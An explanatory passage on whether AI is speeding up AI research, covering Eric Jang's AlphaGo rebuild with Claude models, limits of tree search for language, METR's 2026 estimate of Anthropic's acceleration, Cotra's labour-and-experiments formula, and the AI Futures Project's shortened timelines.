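AlphaEvolve is an example of what the top row can contribute. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. By the speed-up formula, that piece must have taken up about 5% of the training time. The gain was easy to verify, but any such gain is limited by the share of training time that the improved part takes up.

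Eric Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he did much of his project to rebuild AlphaGo with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7. He said the models were excellent at improving a score. Older automatic tuning could only adjust numbers that a person had listed beforehand, whereas these models would detect that one layer of the network was learning too slowly and rewrite the code. They could also run almost any experiment he described, plot the results and suggest explanations.

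The models were much worse at deciding which experiment should come next. Jang kept a tree of his experiments, and several branches led nowhere. One was an attempt to save computing by re-searching old board positions instead of playing whole games. The models would continue down such a branch without checking whether it still made sense. Jang also had to find some of the faults in his system himself, by asking the model the right question about a suspicious result. He thinks more capable models may overcome this, and those he used were soon out of date.

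He spent a large part of his budget working out which experiments to run. Exploratory work cost about $4,000, and the final run cost $3,000. At one point he tried to measure how performance grows with network size, but a bug in his search had corrupted the data. The measurements looked fine, and an automatic score would not have revealed the bug.

Small experiments can replace large ones when results change predictably with scale. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, a 2021 paper by Andy Jones that Jang cites, used small boards to predict how much computing a larger board would need. If more of AI research worked like this, the third row of the table would move up towards the second. But Patel mentioned rumours that at some AI companies, ideas that each worked alone combined badly and ruined a training run. He also asked how an automatic process in 2015 could have recognised the first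 paper on scaling laws as important and not just another plot.

Jang proposed using Go as the final check on a whole research project. An AI could redesign the network, training and infrastructure, and the win rate against KataGo would show whether it had succeeded. He hoped the AI's research skills would then carry over to fields such as biology. As evidence, he cited DeepMind, whose staff spent years on games before building language models. Patel was unconvinced, because Google's attachment to older methods may also have slowed it down.

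### Why tree search transfers poorly to language

AlphaZero's search improves every move before the game is over, so AI companies would need the final score much less often if the method worked directly on language. Jang explained that it doesn't work because the search depends on trying the same move many times. Its formula gives each move a bonus that shrinks as the number of visits, N(s,a), grows. Go has at most 361 moves in a position, but a language model chooses from about 100,000 tokens at each step, so even a 20-token sentence has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. Two samples of the next sentence will almost never match, so every count stays at 0 or 1 and can't guide the search.

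The other difficulty is the value estimate. A trained network can estimate who is ahead in a half-finished game of Go. Nobody has an equally reliable way to score a half-finished argument, so the search can't stop early. The search may also favour steps that are correct but obvious and never reach the idea that solves the problem. Jang doesn't rule out a return of tree search, particularly in mathematics, where an argument branches and backtracks more like a game than a business negotiation does. Language models already do something similar when they write out an approach, abandon it because it isn't working and go back.

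Without search, one score has to cover a whole attempt, and Patel pointed out that this problem gets worse as tasks get longer. A model may have to work on a project for two days before its success can be scored. The research tasks at the bottom of the table are the longest.

### Evidence that AI research is speeding up

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as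 fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 when the benchmarks are analysed in other ways, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the bottleneck analysis was among the parts removed.

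Doubling the overall pace requires much more than doubling the researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve because companies use more computing to train them and because researchers find better algorithms. If algorithms supplied a share *m* of earlier progress and the growth of computing stays the same, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

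1 + 1/m

That is 3 if *m* is a half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds. Allowing for other uncertainties, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. She assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiments)

With the same number of experiments, labour has to increase 4 to 9 times (the square of 2 to 3). New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her estimate is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold speed-up, though people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves.

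Her formula is more optimistic than the speed-up formula. Suppose thinking and experiments each take half of a project. Under the speed-up formula, faster thinking can at most double the pace. Under Cotra's, 100 times the labour makes discovery ten times as fast, and there is no ceiling, because researchers can make up for scarce experiments by choosing and designing them better. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a stricter case for programming, in which other work was half of the job and programming can't replace any of it. Even instant code could then at most double what a team produces. AI research probably lies between these two cases, and is closer to Cotra's formula the more that small runs can substitute for large ones.

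### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project, a well-known group of forecasters, to change its mind. The group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sharply shortened its timelines.

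The forecasters predict when two kinds of AI will arrive. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which they give a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

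From METR's figures they estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. (Eighty per cent of the measured increase gives about the same number: 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.) They then extend several trends:

| What they extend | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
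| Speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates agree quite closely, but they aren't independent. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and several methods rely on the same few months of acceleration. The forecasters' own record also shows how uncertain this is, since they overestimated the pace of progress and then underestimated it within about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August 2026, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now believe has happened.

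Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that forecasts of this kind rely too much on benchmarks. He compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own employees' use of AI, using the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Extending METR's benchmark trend gives a length 33 times what OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times what Google found. The original *AI 2027* scenario gives a length more than 100 times what either company found. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because task lengths inside OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

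### Faster research and general ability

Whether AI research can speed itself up is a separate question from whether the resulting AI would be good at everything else, and the evidence for a speedup is stronger. Much of the work can be scored quickly, METR found acceleration at one leading company, and more capable models can work on better algorithms without waiting for results from patients or voters. The remaining doubt is about the tasks in the lower rows of the table. If choosing what to study stays difficult for AI, people will limit the pace, as they did in Jang's project.

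METR's finding is much weaker evidence on the second question, because it is based on a collection of benchmarks. Amodei and Reed both expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but they disagree about whether performance outside the benchmarks would follow. Reed would predict the widening gap Naam describes between benchmarks and real work, but that gap only shows that real work is improving more slowly, not that it has stopped improving.

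The forecasts depend on skills transferring from one task to another. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in July 2027, it would have about six months to produce AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In that time a laboratory could run a little over 200 reactions lasting 20 hours each, one after another, but nobody could complete a 52-week drug trial. To become an expert at developing drugs, the AI would have to learn almost entirely from existing records and from practice on other tasks.
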